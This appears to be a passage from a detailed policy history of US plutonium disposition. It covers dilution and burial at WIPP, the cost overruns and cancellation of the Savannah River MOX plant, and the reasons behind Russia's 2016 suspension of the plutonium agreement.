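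Two of these cans go into a steel pipe inside a 55-gallon drum, so each drum holds about 300 grams of plutonium, and 34 tonnes would fill about 113,000 drums. Trucks carry up to 42 drums at a time to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a government repository mined in salt 655 meters below the New Mexico desert. Salt creeps slowly under pressure and should encase the drums within a few decades after the repository closes.

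At the planned peak of 6,000 drums a year, filling them all would take about 19 years. The Energy Department allowed 31 years for the whole program, from the first designs in 2018 to the last drum in 2049. The US Army Corps of Engineers reviewed the plan and was 70 percent confident that the work would be finished by 2056. Even that date may be optimistic, because by September 2019 the department had diluted only 52 kilograms of a separate 6 tonnes of surplus plutonium and had sent none of it to WIPP.

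A state that wanted the plutonium back would have to bring up the drums and separate the plutonium from the powder. The committee couldn't discuss the chemistry in detail because the recipe is secret, but it presumed that the US government could recover the plutonium. Workers would not need the heavily shielded, remote-controlled equipment that used fuel requires. At 4 kilograms per warhead, each warhead would take the plutonium from about 14 drums, and that plutonium would be as suitable for weapons as when it was buried.

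### The argument over reversibility

Supporters of irradiation argue that it is the only one of these methods that changes the plutonium in a way chemists cannot undo. Reprocessing can remove the uranium and radioactive waste from used fuel, but it can't turn plutonium-240 back into plutonium-239. A country with an existing arsenal has designed and tested its warheads with weapons-grade plutonium. If it had only irradiated plutonium, it would have to change those designs, perhaps without being able to test the new ones. Russian negotiators had made this argument since the 1990s.

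The National Academies committee chaired by Robert Dynes did not go that far, but it agreed that dilution was weaker. It counted four barriers to recovering plutonium from used MOX fuel: the chemical form, the isotopic mix, the radiation, and the size and weight of the assemblies. It counted two for diluted plutonium: the chemical mixture, and the physical barrier of the container and burial. It concluded that diluted plutonium did not meet the spent fuel standard.

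That conclusion depends more on the missing radiation than on the isotopes. The Academy's original committee had approved immobilization, which surrounds the plutonium with radioactive waste but leaves it weapons-grade. Russia had accepted this method for part of the American stock in 2000, so its objection to methods that leave the isotopes unchanged was not absolute, at least for a minority of the material.

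The Energy Department replied that burial would make up for the missing barriers, but its own regulatory filings undermine that claim. The Environmental Protection Agency requires the department to show that it could remove waste from WIPP after closure. In its original 1996 application, the department said it was "technically feasible to remove the waste any time" in the next 10,000 years. It proposed digging a space about three feet high beneath the drums and knocking them down into it with a hydraulic breaker. Its archives would also record where the more radioactive containers were. The rule is meant to let people correct a mistake, but under it the US government has formally certified that it can reverse its own disposal.

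Some doubt that the United States would ever want to dig up buried plutonium. It still has 38.4 tonnes in weapons or available for them, enough for about 9,600 warheads. According to *Sociotechnical risks posed by the geologic disposal of weapons plutonium*, the plan is to bury only about a third of the American stockpile. A government that wanted more warheads would use its stored plutonium long before it started mining. American officials reasoned the same way about Russia in the 1990s, according to the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel and his co-author Takubo.

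Other physicists doubt that the isotopic change matters much. If reactor-grade plutonium can also make a reliable bomb, as Diakov holds, irradiation makes the material less convenient but not safe. This applies most to terrorists or a state building its first weapon, since they have no tested designs to protect and might accept a crude bomb. The main obstacles for them are the radiation and the difficulty of reaching the material.

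Used MOX fuel may be no harder to reach than buried diluted plutonium, because the United States has no repository for used fuel and keeps most of it in pools and steel casks at power stations. A government would need a reprocessing plant to recover plutonium from the used fuel. Recovering the diluted plutonium would require a mine, but the chemical equipment would be simpler. The committee's count of four barriers against two describes the materials well, but it doesn't measure how long either government would take to recover enough plutonium for a warhead.

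The argument about reserves is convincing as long as the reserves are large. With 38 tonnes available above ground, another 34 tonnes in a salt mine adds little to what the United States could do in a crisis. If the two countries cut their arsenals to a few hundred warheads and disposed of the rest of their plutonium, the buried 34 tonnes would become the largest source of material for rebuilding, and its isotopic mix would matter a great deal. As Diakov pointed out, the argument about reserves also weakens the case for disposal in general.

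Monitoring could make burial more credible, because a rival that can see digging has time to respond. But no underground sensors were planned for WIPP after closure, and the National Academies committee warned that another state or a group with enough mining expertise might remove drums unnoticed. The IAEA was still working out how to verify material in any deep repository. In September 2019 the manager of the dilution program indicated that the United States might start burying the plutonium even if IAEA inspection procedures were not in place.

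## Why the American fuel plant failed

The United States had committed its 34 tonnes of plutonium to MOX fuel but had no plant to make the fuel. Shaw AREVA MOX Services, a joint venture with the French nuclear company Areva, began building one at Savannah River in August 2007. According to *Plutonium Disposition Program* (2014) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, the Energy Department had approved a price of $4.8 billion and an opening date of September 2016. The department ended the contract in October 2018, with the building still unfinished.

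The plans for the plant, officially the MOX Fuel Fabrication Facility, called for about 300 process systems, 23,000 instruments and 85 miles of pipe. A smaller building would solidify the plant's liquid waste. The department had also planned a separate plant to take apart pits and convert them to oxide, but canceled it in January 2012 after spending $730 million. By then that plant's estimated cost was at least $4.5 billion. Some of its work moved to the fuel plant, raising the fuel plant's cost by $262 million.

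### The estimates

In 2002 the department expected the whole MOX program to cost $3.8 billion over about 20 years. By 2007 it expected the fuel plant alone to cost more than that. In 2012 the contractor proposed raising the plant's price to $7.7 billion, and in April 2013 the department announced that MOX might be unaffordable. It slowed the work and began looking for alternatives.

Several groups then re-estimated the cost. A panel of department officials, the Plutonium Disposition Working Group (2014), compared five disposal methods. Congress wanted an independent check. Hart, Brown and colleagues carried it out for the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center, in *Plutonium Disposition Study Options Independent Assessment* (2015). The contractor's board hired High Bridge Associates, a consulting firm, to criticize that assessment. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz then asked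 the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory to reconcile the competing figures. The director's panel of experts reported within eight weeks, in *Final Report of the Plutonium Disposition Red Team* (Mason, 2015). The US Army Corps of Engineers estimated the plant's cost for the department in 2013 and again in 2016.

The first table covers only the construction of the fuel plant.

| Date | Author | Construction cost | Plant ready |
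|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | Energy Department | $4.8 billion | September 2016 |
| December 2008 | Energy Department | $4.9 billion | October 2016 |
| 2012 | Contractor | $7.7 billion | November 2019 |
| April 2014 | Plutonium Disposition Working Group | About $10.5 billion, including $4 billion already spent | 2028 |
| April 2015 | Hart and colleagues, budget of $500 million a year | No separate total | 2044 |
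| April 2015 | Hart and colleagues, budget of $375 million a year | No separate total | 2100 |
| August 2015 | Mason | No new total | About 2033, with much higher funding |
| 2016 | Army Corps of Engineers | About $17 billion | 2048 |

The second table shows lifecycle costs, which also include preparing the plutonium, running the plant and getting the fuel into reactors. From 2014 on, most estimators left out money already spent. Only some figures include decades of future inflation, so the rows are not directly comparable.

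| Date | Author | MOX | Dilution | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Energy Department | $3.8 billion | – | 2001 dollars |
| April 2013 | Energy Department draft | $24.2 billion | – | Includes $5.2 billion already spent |
| April 2014 | Plutonium Disposition Working Group | $25.1 billion | $8.8 billion | Remaining cost, with inflation |
| April 2015 | Hart and colleagues, $500 million cap | $47.5 billion | $17.2 billion | Remaining cost, with inflation |
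| April 2015 | Hart and colleagues, $500 million cap | $27.2 billion | $13.1 billion | Remaining cost, 2014 dollars |
| April 2015 | Hart and colleagues, $375 million cap | $110.4 billion | $17.2 billion | Remaining cost, with inflation |
| April 2015 | Hart and colleagues, $375 million cap | $29.8 billion | $13.1 billion | Remaining cost, 2014 dollars |
| June 2015 | High Bridge, for the contractor's board | $20.6 billion | $20.0 billion | 2014 dollars |
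| May 2018 | Energy Department | $49.4 billion | $19.9 billion | With inflation |

The agreement among the 2014 and 2015 estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Mason points out that only the contractor in 2012 and the Army Corps in 2013 had built up an estimate of the plant from its parts. Everyone else adjusted those two estimates.

### Building before the design was finished

The head of the department's project office later judged that the design had been about 58 percent complete when the department approved the price in April 2007. Guidance to wait until a design was 90 percent complete came only in 2012 (Power Magazine). But reviewers had already warned the department in July 2006 that parts of the estimate relied on designs that were less than half finished, and that the contractor had underestimated the cost of installing equipment by almost $160 million and the labor by nearly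 3 million hours.

The most important components, such as gloveboxes, cost an average of 60 percent more than planned once the contractor had finished designing them. One supplier's 2008 bid was four times what the same company had estimated in 2005. The contractor also found that the plant needed 33 percent more pipe and that each foot took up to 26 percent more labor to install. Together, these changes would raise the labor needed for piping by as much as two-thirds.

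Officials first told GAO that the unfinished design of key components accounted for more than half of the increase, but admitted that they had no formal analysis to support this. The waste building next to the plant suggests that a finished design would not have been enough to prevent cost increases. Its design was about 90 percent complete when construction started, yet hundreds of design changes followed and its price rose 20 percent, from $344.5 million to $414.1 million. The contractor proposed a much larger increase of 60 percent for the fuel plant.

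### A French design under American rules

The contractor based the plant on two that Areva ran in France, at La Hague and Melox. Using a process that already worked should have lowered the risk, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, had different requirements from the French regulator. The plant needed more safety systems than the planners had expected, and officials told GAO that neither they nor the contractor had understood how much it would cost to show that the building could withstand an earthquake. The department knew about the general problem before it approved the budget. According to the minutes of a July 2006 meeting, adapting the design had already added $1.1 billion.

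The American nuclear industry had also built very little for more than 20 years. Few suppliers still met nuclear quality standards, and the contractor had to station its own inspectors at their factories. Other nuclear projects started up nearby and hired away the project's staff. In one year, more than 15 percent of its engineers and technical staff left for other nuclear jobs that paid at least 25 percent more. Over several years, nearly all the construction managers left.

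The contractor blamed much of the overrun on this revival of nuclear construction. The department replied that it had hired the company for its knowledge of the market and expected its estimates to allow for such risks. The contractor had reported in October 2006 that qualified suppliers were scarce, but it gave few details and made no recommendations. Both sides therefore knew about the shortage before they agreed on a price.

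### Weak oversight

The department paid all of the contractor's allowable costs and could punish poor performance mainly by withholding fees. By November 2013 it had withheld $45.1 million, about 1.6 percent of the contractor's proposed $2.9 billion cost increase. The contractor could still earn back $36.5 million of this if it finished on time and within the approved cost.

The department was also slow to react. In spring 2011 its reviewers found that the project team would have to save about $364 million to stay within budget, but the department didn't start revising the estimate until January 2012. It then listed the causes of the overrun without investigating why they had arisen, because its rules didn't require that. Its $24.2 billion lifecycle estimate had no independent check, so GAO judged the figure not credible. In January 2014 the department promised to finish a root-cause analysis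 by the end of September (Center for Public Integrity (2014)). When Mason and his panel visited in 2015, they could not tell whether anyone had acted on it.

The panel also found that federal managers and the contractor disagreed about how much of the plant was finished. Federal managers said the contractor had done the easy purchasing first to make its progress look good, then used those results to predict the cost of harder work. Mason thought neither side could reliably project the remaining cost from the work so far, because installation normally starts slowly, speeds up in the middle and slows again at the end.

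### No buyers for the fuel

No electricity company had agreed to use the plant's MOX fuel. The Energy Department had talked to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility. It had also negotiated terms under which Areva could sell MOX to its own customers, but left that agreement unsigned while it studied alternatives. Utilities would have had to modify their reactors and change their licenses to use MOX, and they already had a supply of ordinary uranium fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Further increase in the cost of U.S. plutonium disposition program* (2014) reports that utilities would probably have wanted the government to pay them a fee, and cites this as one reason an Energy Department study put the total cost as high as $34 billion.

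The lack of customers also made the plant harder to plan. Different reactors need different fuel assemblies, and Hart and colleagues could not tell how far the plant's layout, equipment and staffing allowed for these differences. Partly for that reason, they estimated a 75 percent chance that the plant would make fuel more slowly than planned.

### What low budgets did to the estimates

From 2013 to 2015, Congress gave the project $1.23 billion, much less than the roughly $1.83 billion the contractor had planned for. With the $3.4 billion spent by the end of fiscal year 2012, the total came to about $4.7 billion, nearly the full price approved in 2007.

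Low budgets were wasteful because most of the money went on fixed costs, such as guarding the site, managing the project and keeping staff. Mason estimated that out of $350 million a year, only about $100 million paid for new construction. The time needed to finish is roughly

years = remaining work / (annual budget − fixed costs).

The contractor estimated the remaining work at $1.5 billion. At $350 million a year, finishing the plant would take 15 years and cost $5.25 billion. At $500 million a year, with the same fixed costs, it would take six years and cost $3 billion. These figures are optimistic, because nobody had verified the contractor's estimate and the calculation includes no allowance for mistakes. The panel itself estimated up to 15 years of construction and three of testing, even if annual funding for the whole MOX program rose from about $400 million to $700–800 million.

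Hart and colleagues reached far longer schedules because they held the annual budget flat while prices rose. They assumed that construction costs would grow by 4 percent a year and most labor costs by 2 percent. If all costs grow by 4 percent, each year's $350 million buys less than the last, and even endless payments buy only about $9 billion of work at today's prices, so a project that needs more can never be finished. They concluded that the plant would never be finished at $350 million a year. At $375 million, it would be complete in 2100, and the last plutonium would be gone around 2115.

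High Bridge argued that this assessment overstated the risks of MOX and understated those of dilution. Mason agreed with some of the criticism. He called the extreme schedules artifacts of the method, since they assumed that Congress and the department would tolerate a badly run project forever. He also thought the assumed running costs were too high. The contractor expected to run the plant for about $330 million a year, and similar plants in France and Britain cost about $250 million and $200 million a year. The department's own reviewers, however, thought even $500 million might be too low. South Carolina's politicians, led by Senator Lindsey Graham, accused the department of underfunding the project and then using the resulting estimates to cancel it.

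The $110.4 billion estimate is mostly future inflation. In 2014 dollars, lowering the annual funding cap from $500 million to $375 million raised the cost by only $2.6 billion, from $27.2 billion to $29.8 billion. Low budgets do not explain the original overrun, because the contractor's price had risen to $7.7 billion by 2012 even assuming full funding. By 2015, the funding and performance problems were making each other worse. Uncertain funding drove away the best workers, performance fell, and Congress became less willing to pay.

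### Was dilution really cheaper?

The Plutonium Disposition Working Group divided the remaining costs into three parts, which show where dilution saves money.

| Remaining cost | MOX | Dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $6.46 billion | $0.29 billion |
| Operation | $10.26 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Other, including plutonium preparation | $8.40 billion | $5.49 billion |
| Total | $25.12 billion | $8.78 billion |

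Even if the fuel plant had been finished for free, MOX would have cost another $18.7 billion, more than twice as much as dilution. On these numbers, a cheaper plant would not have saved the program. Once the oxide is made, dilution needs little more than a few extra gloveboxes and space in an existing repository.

High Bridge made the two methods look almost equal, at $20.6 billion and $20.0 billion, by halving the MOX program's risk allowance to $3.7 billion and quadrupling dilution's to $9.3 billion. Mason found the second change hard to believe, because dilution is much simpler. He agreed with Hart and colleagues that the worst case for dilution was cheaper than the best case for MOX. Lyman's *Disposing of Excess Weapon Plutonium* (2014), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, also favored dilution as the best of many bad options, despite a recent radioactive leak at the New Mexico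 repository.

The estimate for dilution depended on Russia accepting the method and on the repository having more room, and the department controlled neither. Diluted plutonium from 13 tonnes could fill as much as 68 percent of the space not yet promised to other waste, so 34 tonnes could need almost twice the available space. Mason thought that denser packing and a different way of counting volume could solve the space problem.

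High Bridge was right that the early figures for dilution were too low. The department's new estimate, completed in March 2018 (GAO's *Case Study 8*), was $19.9 billion, more than double the working group's. But dilution was still much cheaper than MOX in every comparison except the one the contractor's board paid for. The working group estimated that immobilization would cost $28.7 billion, more than MOX.

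### South Carolina's hold on the project

South Carolina had more influence than most states that host a federal project, because the government was sending it plutonium before there was any way to process it. In 2002 Governor Jim Hodges tried to block the shipments. Congress responded with a law meant to ensure the plutonium would not stay. If the fuel plant missed its production target, the Department of Energy had to remove a tonne of plutonium a year or pay the state $1 million a day, up to $100 million a year. Congress later delayed the deadlines, so the payments were due from 2016 to 2021.

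Meanwhile, starting in 2007, the department moved more surplus plutonium to Savannah River from Hanford in Washington State and from the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, which saved money on guards at those sites. If the plant were canceled, South Carolina would lose the jobs and still have the plutonium.

In 2014, the Obama administration proposed stopping construction and putting the plant on standby. South Carolina sued, and rather than cancel the plant, Congress kept construction going at around $340 million a year. According to Mason's figures, that was enough to keep the site running but paid for very little building, so the plant came little closer to opening.

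The first penalties came due in January 2016. The department had neither made fuel nor removed the required tonne. It did not pay, because the law made the payments "subject to the availability of appropriations". The state sued again, and in December 2017 a federal judge ordered the department to remove one tonne within two years.

### Termination and settlement

At the end of 2017 Congress allowed the Energy Secretary to stop construction if he certified that another method would cost less than about half as much as finishing the MOX program. Secretary Rick Perry did so in May 2018. The department estimated $19.9 billion for dilution and $49.4 billion for MOX, a ratio of 40 percent. The margin might have been narrower in constant dollars. Under the $500 million cap, the 2015 estimates by Hart and colleagues gave a ratio of 48 percent in constant dollars and 36 percent with inflation included.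 Inflation lowered the ratio because MOX would take longer, with more of its spending in later years.

South Carolina won an injunction in June, arguing that without the plant the state could become a permanent store for plutonium. An appeals court suspended the injunction on 9 October, and the department terminated the contract the next day. In January 2019 the appeals court ruled that the state had no standing to sue, because the harm it feared was too speculative.

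South Carolina still had a claim for unpaid penalties. In August 2020 the federal government agreed to pay the state $600 million, equal to the maximum penalty of $100 million for each of the six years from 2016 to 2021. The department also promised to remove the remaining 9.5 tonnes of plutonium covered by the dispute by 2037. In return, the state agreed not to sue over that plutonium before then.

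## How a change of method became a reason to suspend

Russia suspended the plutonium agreement in October 2016, two years before the Energy Department ended the fuel plant's contract. Congress was still funding the plant's construction at Savannah River, but the Obama administration had announced that it wanted to dilute and bury the plutonium instead. The administration needed Russia's written consent for this change but had not formally requested it. Russian officials cited the American plan as one of several reasons for the suspension.

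### What Washington told Moscow

The Energy Department reconsidered MOX in public. In June 2013 its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which ran the program, said in a fact sheet that it was slowing the project while it looked for "options to complete the mission more efficiently". *Russia Suspends Bilateral Agreement with United States Disposal of Weapons-Grade Plutonium* (2017), a case report from the American Society of International Law, quotes the passage. The fact sheet described MOX as the current strategy for carrying out the agreement with Russia, so officials knew they were reviewing a treaty commitment as well as a construction project.

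In 2015 Mason's panel thought dilution met the requirements for permanent disposal, but warned that this was subject to Russian agreement and that the decision would be "as much political as technical". The panel was fairly hopeful that Russia would agree, because the United States had accommodated Russia's wish in 2010 to use fast reactors and could ask for similar treatment. Prominent American experts also cited the 2010 change as a precedent in a letter to the Energy Secretary, according to IPFM's *Russia raises concerns about changes in U.S. plutonium disposition plan* (2016).

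In February 2016 the administration asked Congress to end the MOX project and pay for early work on dilution. By late April, Podvig writes, it had not yet made a formal request to Russia, partly because Congress might still decide to continue the project. On 11 April a State Department spokesperson told reporters that the two countries would not need to renegotiate the agreement. Podvig thought this was true only in the sense that they would not have to start from scratch. Later that month Thomas Countryman, a senior State Department official, said of the change of method, "I expect at some point we will discuss that" (Space Daily).

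The two sides disagree about whether American officials tried to raise the subject informally. In *U.S.-Russian Plutonium Disposition Deal Collapses Under Weight of MOX Battle* (Tabirian, 2016), Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that American officials had wanted to explain dilution to the Russians, who refused to start negotiating until Congress had decided. *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* (Reif, 2016) also attributes the lack of formal talks to Moscow's decision to wait for Congress. But ExchangeMonitor, a trade news service, reported that Mikhail Ulyanov, who headed the Russian Foreign Ministry's arms control department, told the United Nations that Washington had breached the agreement by failing to consult Russia.

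Both accounts could be accurate. American officials may have offered a briefing without sending the formal notice Ulyanov had in mind. But if Russia turned down that briefing, it had little reason to complain that nobody had consulted it. Lyman did not work for the government, and neither side has published a record of the contacts.

By then the plan was stuck. The plant's supporters in Congress argued that funding should continue because Russia might not consent to any other method. Russia was waiting for Congress to decide, and the administration was reluctant to ask for Russia's consent while Congress might still overrule it. Either government could have broken the deadlock by opening talks on dilution as a possible method before a final decision on the plant.

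### Putin's complaint

At the end of March 2016, a Russian expert said Moscow was prepared to accept a new American method if assured that the process was irreversible (ExchangeMonitor, *Russia Could OK New U.S. Plutonium Disposition Plan*, 2016). On 7 April, President Putin himself raised the subject at a forum for regional journalists in St. Petersburg. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, thought the organizers had planted the question.

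Putin said that both countries had agreed to build special plants, but that only Russia had done so. The United States now planned to dilute its plutonium and store it in containers, he said, which would preserve what he called "breakout potential" because the plutonium could be "retrieved, reprocessed and converted into weapons-grade plutonium again". He said Russia would have to think about how to respond. He also gave the dispute as one of two reasons for declining Obama's invitation to the previous week's nuclear summit in Washington. The other was that he felt the organizers had offered Russia a secondary role (The Moscow Times (2016)).

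He was largely right about the plants. Sergei Kiriyenko, who signed the 1998 research agreement as prime minister and later ran the state nuclear company Rosatom, said Russia had built its fuel plant in two and a half years for a little over $200 million. But Russia was also behind schedule. Tabirian notes that the agreement's targets were 2011–2012 for Russia's fuel plant and 2012–2013 for the BN-800. The reactor reached full power only in August 2016.

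Putin's objection to dilution also had some basis in the agreement's history. IPFM points out that dilution lacked the radiation barrier that both methods in the 2000 text provided. Rosatom took a stricter position than Russia had in 2000, when it accepted immobilization for some of the American stock. Rosatom's spokesman said that only a change in the isotopes was irreversible and that "any chemical method is reversible", as quoted in *Dealing with Russia's concerns about the isotopics of disposed plutonium* (Lyman and von Hippel, 2016).

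Putin did not say that Russia would refuse its consent. Podvig reported that Rosatom officials would probably never advise their government to treat dilution as equivalent to irradiation. But they would also say that Russia did not particularly care what the United States did with its surplus plutonium, and that burying it "as is" would be acceptable. Podvig expected the decision to be political and thought Putin's public complaint had made a compromise much harder.

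Russia also stood to gain by withholding consent, because the plant's supporters in Congress could then keep the United States spending on MOX, and Moscow could accuse Washington of breaking its word. South Carolina's senators, Lindsey Graham and Tim Scott, soon cited Putin's remarks as proof that the United States had to finish the plant.

### The decree and the law

Putin ordered the suspension of the agreement and its two protocols on 3 October 2016. IPFM's *Decree by the President of the Russian Federation* (2016) gives an English translation of the order. He cited a "radical change of circumstances", a threat to strategic stability from unfriendly American actions, and the United States' inability to meet its disposal obligations. The decree does not mention dilution. The order took effect at once, but the suspension was to begin 120 days after the United States received notice, which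 meant 31 January 2017 at the earliest, eleven days after Obama left office.

On the same day Putin sent parliament a bill with the conditions for resuming the agreement. TASS's *Russia may restart plutonium deal if US cancels Magnitsky Act* quotes them at length. The United States would have to:

- reduce its troops and military infrastructure in the countries that had joined NATO after 1 September 2000 to the level on the day the agreement and its protocols entered into force;
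- repeal the Magnitsky Act, a 2012 law that imposed sanctions on Russians linked to the death of a whistle-blowing lawyer, and the anti-Russian provisions of a 2014 law supporting Ukraine;
- lift all its other sanctions on Russia and pay compensation for the damage, including losses from the counter-sanctions that Russia had imposed on the United States;
- present a clear plan for the irreversible disposal of its plutonium.

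Tabirian counts nine countries under the NATO condition, including Estonia and Albania. The condition's wording in Russia's own bill implies that the agreement had entered into force. Whether it ever did is disputed, and the wording fits the American account better than IPFM's.

Only the last condition concerned plutonium. It did not require the United States to go back to MOX or to request Russia's consent. The explanatory note sent with the bill did point out that the United States planned to bury plutonium it had promised to irradiate, and that Russian specialists had objected to burial when the two sides were preparing the agreement. But the note began with new NATO command posts in six eastern European countries, NATO aircraft in the Baltic states and American military instructors in Ukraine.

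The lower house passed the bill on 19 October with 445 votes in favor and one abstention (The Moscow Times). The upper house approved it a week later, and it became law on 31 October (TASS, *Putin signs federal law suspending plutonium disposal deal with US*, 2016). The BN-800 entered commercial operation the same day (Tabirian, *Putin Signs PMDA Suspension Legislation*, 2016).

The decree also included a pledge that Russia was not using the plutonium covered by the agreement for nuclear weapons, weapons research or "any other military purposes". One English translation has "is not being used" and another has "shall not be used". The Russian original (Kremlin, 2016) uses the present tense, which Russian drafters commonly use for legal commands, so "shall not be used" is probably closer to the intended meaning.

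This pledge covered all 34 tonnes wherever they were, and in that respect it went further than the agreement's own ban on military use. But it gave inspectors no way to check compliance, and Putin or a later president could revoke it with another decree. According to IPFM, the October law does not contain the pledge. The bill's explanatory note did say that the plutonium remained outside weapons activities, but the note isn't part of the law.

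### The American answer to the charge of breach

The White House called the suspension disappointing. Its press secretary, Josh Earnest, said the United States had been "steadfast since 2011 in implementing our side of the bargain". This overstated the American record, because the administration was trying to close the plant on which its side of the bargain depended. A State Department official called Russia's claims about threats to strategic stability "disingenuous". On 21 October the NNSA told Reif that Russia's decision "only reinforces the administration's intent" to dilute the plutonium, and that dilution would still meet the American commitment to dispose of it.

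The State Department concluded in its April 2018 report to Congress on compliance with arms control agreements that "neither side is in violation", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Russia, U.S. Have Not Violated Plutonium Disposal Agreement, State Dept. Says* (2018). Both countries had missed the 2018 target for starting disposal, but that date was not binding. The department called the Russian move a "purported suspension", which avoided accepting its legal effect. In the following year's report, it wrote that the suspension raised "potential concerns" about whether Russia intended to comply in future (ExchangeMonitor's *State Dept. Has 'Potential Concerns' Over U.S.-Russia Plutonium Disposal Pact*, 2019).

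On the narrow legal question, the American answer is convincing for October 2016. The United States had announced that it wanted to use a method the agreement did not allow, but it had not disposed of any of the 34 tonnes that way and was still building the fuel plant. Darya Dolzikova (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was more sympathetic to the Russian charge, calling it "technically premature" but not inaccurate, because the United States was well on its way to a breach.

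### Did American disregard for consent cause the suspension?

In October 2025, Podvig wrote on his site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, that this was one of the relatively rare cases in which the United States was at fault for violating an agreement. In his view, it decided not to wait for Russia's explicit approval even though it was clearly obliged to. He thinks Russia did not care much about the plutonium itself but had reason to worry about a partner that ignored a binding obligation.

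Others believe that Russia used the plutonium as a pretext in a wider quarrel over Ukraine, sanctions and Syria. Perhaps neither government valued the agreement enough to save it. The dates help test all of these explanations.

| Date | Plutonium program | Wider relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | | Magnitsky Act |
| 2013 | Energy Department slows the MOX project | |
| 2014 | Obama administration proposes putting the plant on standby | US sanctions over Crimea and eastern Ukraine; Russia says it will end most cooperation on securing its nuclear materials |
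| February 2016 | Administration proposes ending MOX and diluting the plutonium | |
| April 2016 | Putin complains about dilution | |
| Late September 2016 | | American threats over the bombing of Aleppo |
| 3 October 2016 | Russia suspends the agreement | Hours later, the US suspends talks on Syria |
| 5 October 2016 | | Russia announces the suspension of two other nuclear agreements |

American conduct supports much of Podvig's criticism. Officials reviewed their options for nearly three years, announced a preferred method and described it to Congress as a budget matter, without making a formal request to Russia. They must have known the rule, because Mason's panel had told them that Russia would need to agree. Dolzikova adds that the Energy Department acknowledged in a report that dilution was not a permitted method. She thinks Moscow would have had less reason to suspect Washington, and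 fewer credible excuses to leave, if the administration had kept it informed or even involved it in the review.

She also thinks the United States should have admitted in 2010 that it could not afford MOX, when Russia was still willing to negotiate. That judgment depends on hindsight, because the contractor did not propose its large price increase until 2012. Her stronger criticism is of the agreement itself, whose negotiators never settled whether they were mainly trying to stop thieves or to stop the two governments from rearming. Dilution could be enough to stop thieves but not governments, so each side could claim to be faithful to the agreement's aim.

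Still, a dispute over consent does not explain why Russia suspended the whole agreement. Russia could have refused consent and insisted on MOX, or called a meeting of the Joint Consultative Commission. The decree mentions no attempt to do either. The bill's conditions for resuming the agreement did not include an American request for consent. When the Russian government explained the 2016 decision again in 2025, it listed the lack of consent only after sanctions, the law on Ukraine, NATO expansion and American forces in eastern Europe (Interfax (2025)).

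Podvig's charge that the United States violated the agreement is more persuasive for the period after October 2018, when the United States terminated the fuel plant's contract and committed itself to dilution. If Russia's suspension was only "purported", as the State Department maintained, the agreement still required the United States to get Russia's consent before disposing of any plutonium by dilution. But the 2018 decision came too late to have caused the suspension.

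### Was the plutonium a pretext?

Dolzikova calls the technical complaints a "red herring". The conditions for resumption are the best evidence for her view. Russia wanted the United States to rearrange its forces in Europe, repeal two laws and pay damages before it would resume a program to dispose of surplus plutonium. Podvig told Tabirian he did not believe the Russians seriously expected anyone to meet these demands. Nine years later, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that "none of these conditions can be fulfilled" because the situation had changed so much (The Moscow Times (2025)).

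Russian officials were fairly open about their motives. Foreign Minister Lavrov called the decision a signal that Washington could not use "the language of force, sanctions and ultimatums" while cooperating only when it suited its own interests. On the day of the decree, he also cited the possibility of recovering diluted plutonium, according to *Putin Suspends U.S.-Russia Plutonium Deal, Blaming NATO, Sanctions, Magnitsky Act* (Eckel (2016)). William Potter, director of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), was not shocked by the suspension but was surprised by how harsh the language was (CNS (2016)).

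Russia suspended two other nuclear agreements that week, one on joint research between nuclear laboratories and one on studies of converting six Russian research reactors to uranium less suitable for weapons. The Foreign Ministry said it was suspending both in retaliation for the sanctions over Ukraine and no longer trusted Washington in such sensitive areas. It did not accuse the United States of changing an agreed method in either case. Russia was therefore willing to suspend nuclear cooperation for political reasons alone, and it might well have suspended the plutonium agreement even if the MOX plant had been on schedule.

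The timing needs more explanation, because by October 2016 the Magnitsky Act was four years old and the first Ukraine sanctions were more than two, and Russia had since finished its fuel plant and started the BN-800. Lyman described the suspension as retaliation for the American decision to break off talks on Syria, but Reif and RFE/RL's *U.S. Says Russia's Suspension Of Weapons-Grade Plutonium Deal 'Big Mistake'* (2016) both report that Putin signed the decree a few hours before Washington announced that decision. He may have expected the break. Dolzikova points to an earlier provocation, a State Department spokesperson's warning days before the decree that Russia would keep sending troops home in body bags if it did not stop bombing Aleppo.

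Some of Dolzikova's other arguments are weaker. She asks why Russia did not leave in 2013, when the United States first considered ending MOX, and suggests that Putin waited to damage Obama's record on nuclear security. But in 2013 the Energy Department was only reviewing its options, and the administration did not commit to dilution until February 2016, so Russia waited eight months rather than three years. She also doubts Russia's sincerity because fast reactors can make more plutonium than they burn, but the 2010 protocol ruled that out for the BN-800.

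Russia's legal argument also suggests that the wider quarrel mattered more. In the explanatory note, Russia described the suspension as a counter-measure consistent with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and relied on a radical change of circumstances. Article 62 of the convention allows this argument only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. American troops in Romania did not make it any harder for Russia to burn plutonium at Beloyarsk. A claim that the United States had broken the agreement would have been more closely related to plutonium disposal, but Russia would have had to show a breach, and in October 2016 it could point mainly to an American plan to change methods.

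Russia's complaint about dilution could have been both genuine and a pretext. Russian specialists had objected to burial since the 1990s, and Putin had raised the issue six months before the crisis over Aleppo. But the American change of plan gave Russia a reason for suspending the agreement that was connected to the agreement itself, so it could blame Washington.

### Did either side want to save it?

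Russia gave up very little by suspending the agreement. Podvig told Tabirian that Russia's disposal program would continue and that "nothing would change on the ground" except the loss of international monitoring. Lyman was less sure, because Russia would be free to run its reactors on civilian plutonium instead. Either way, Russia would keep the new reactor and fuel plant, which it wanted for its own energy program.

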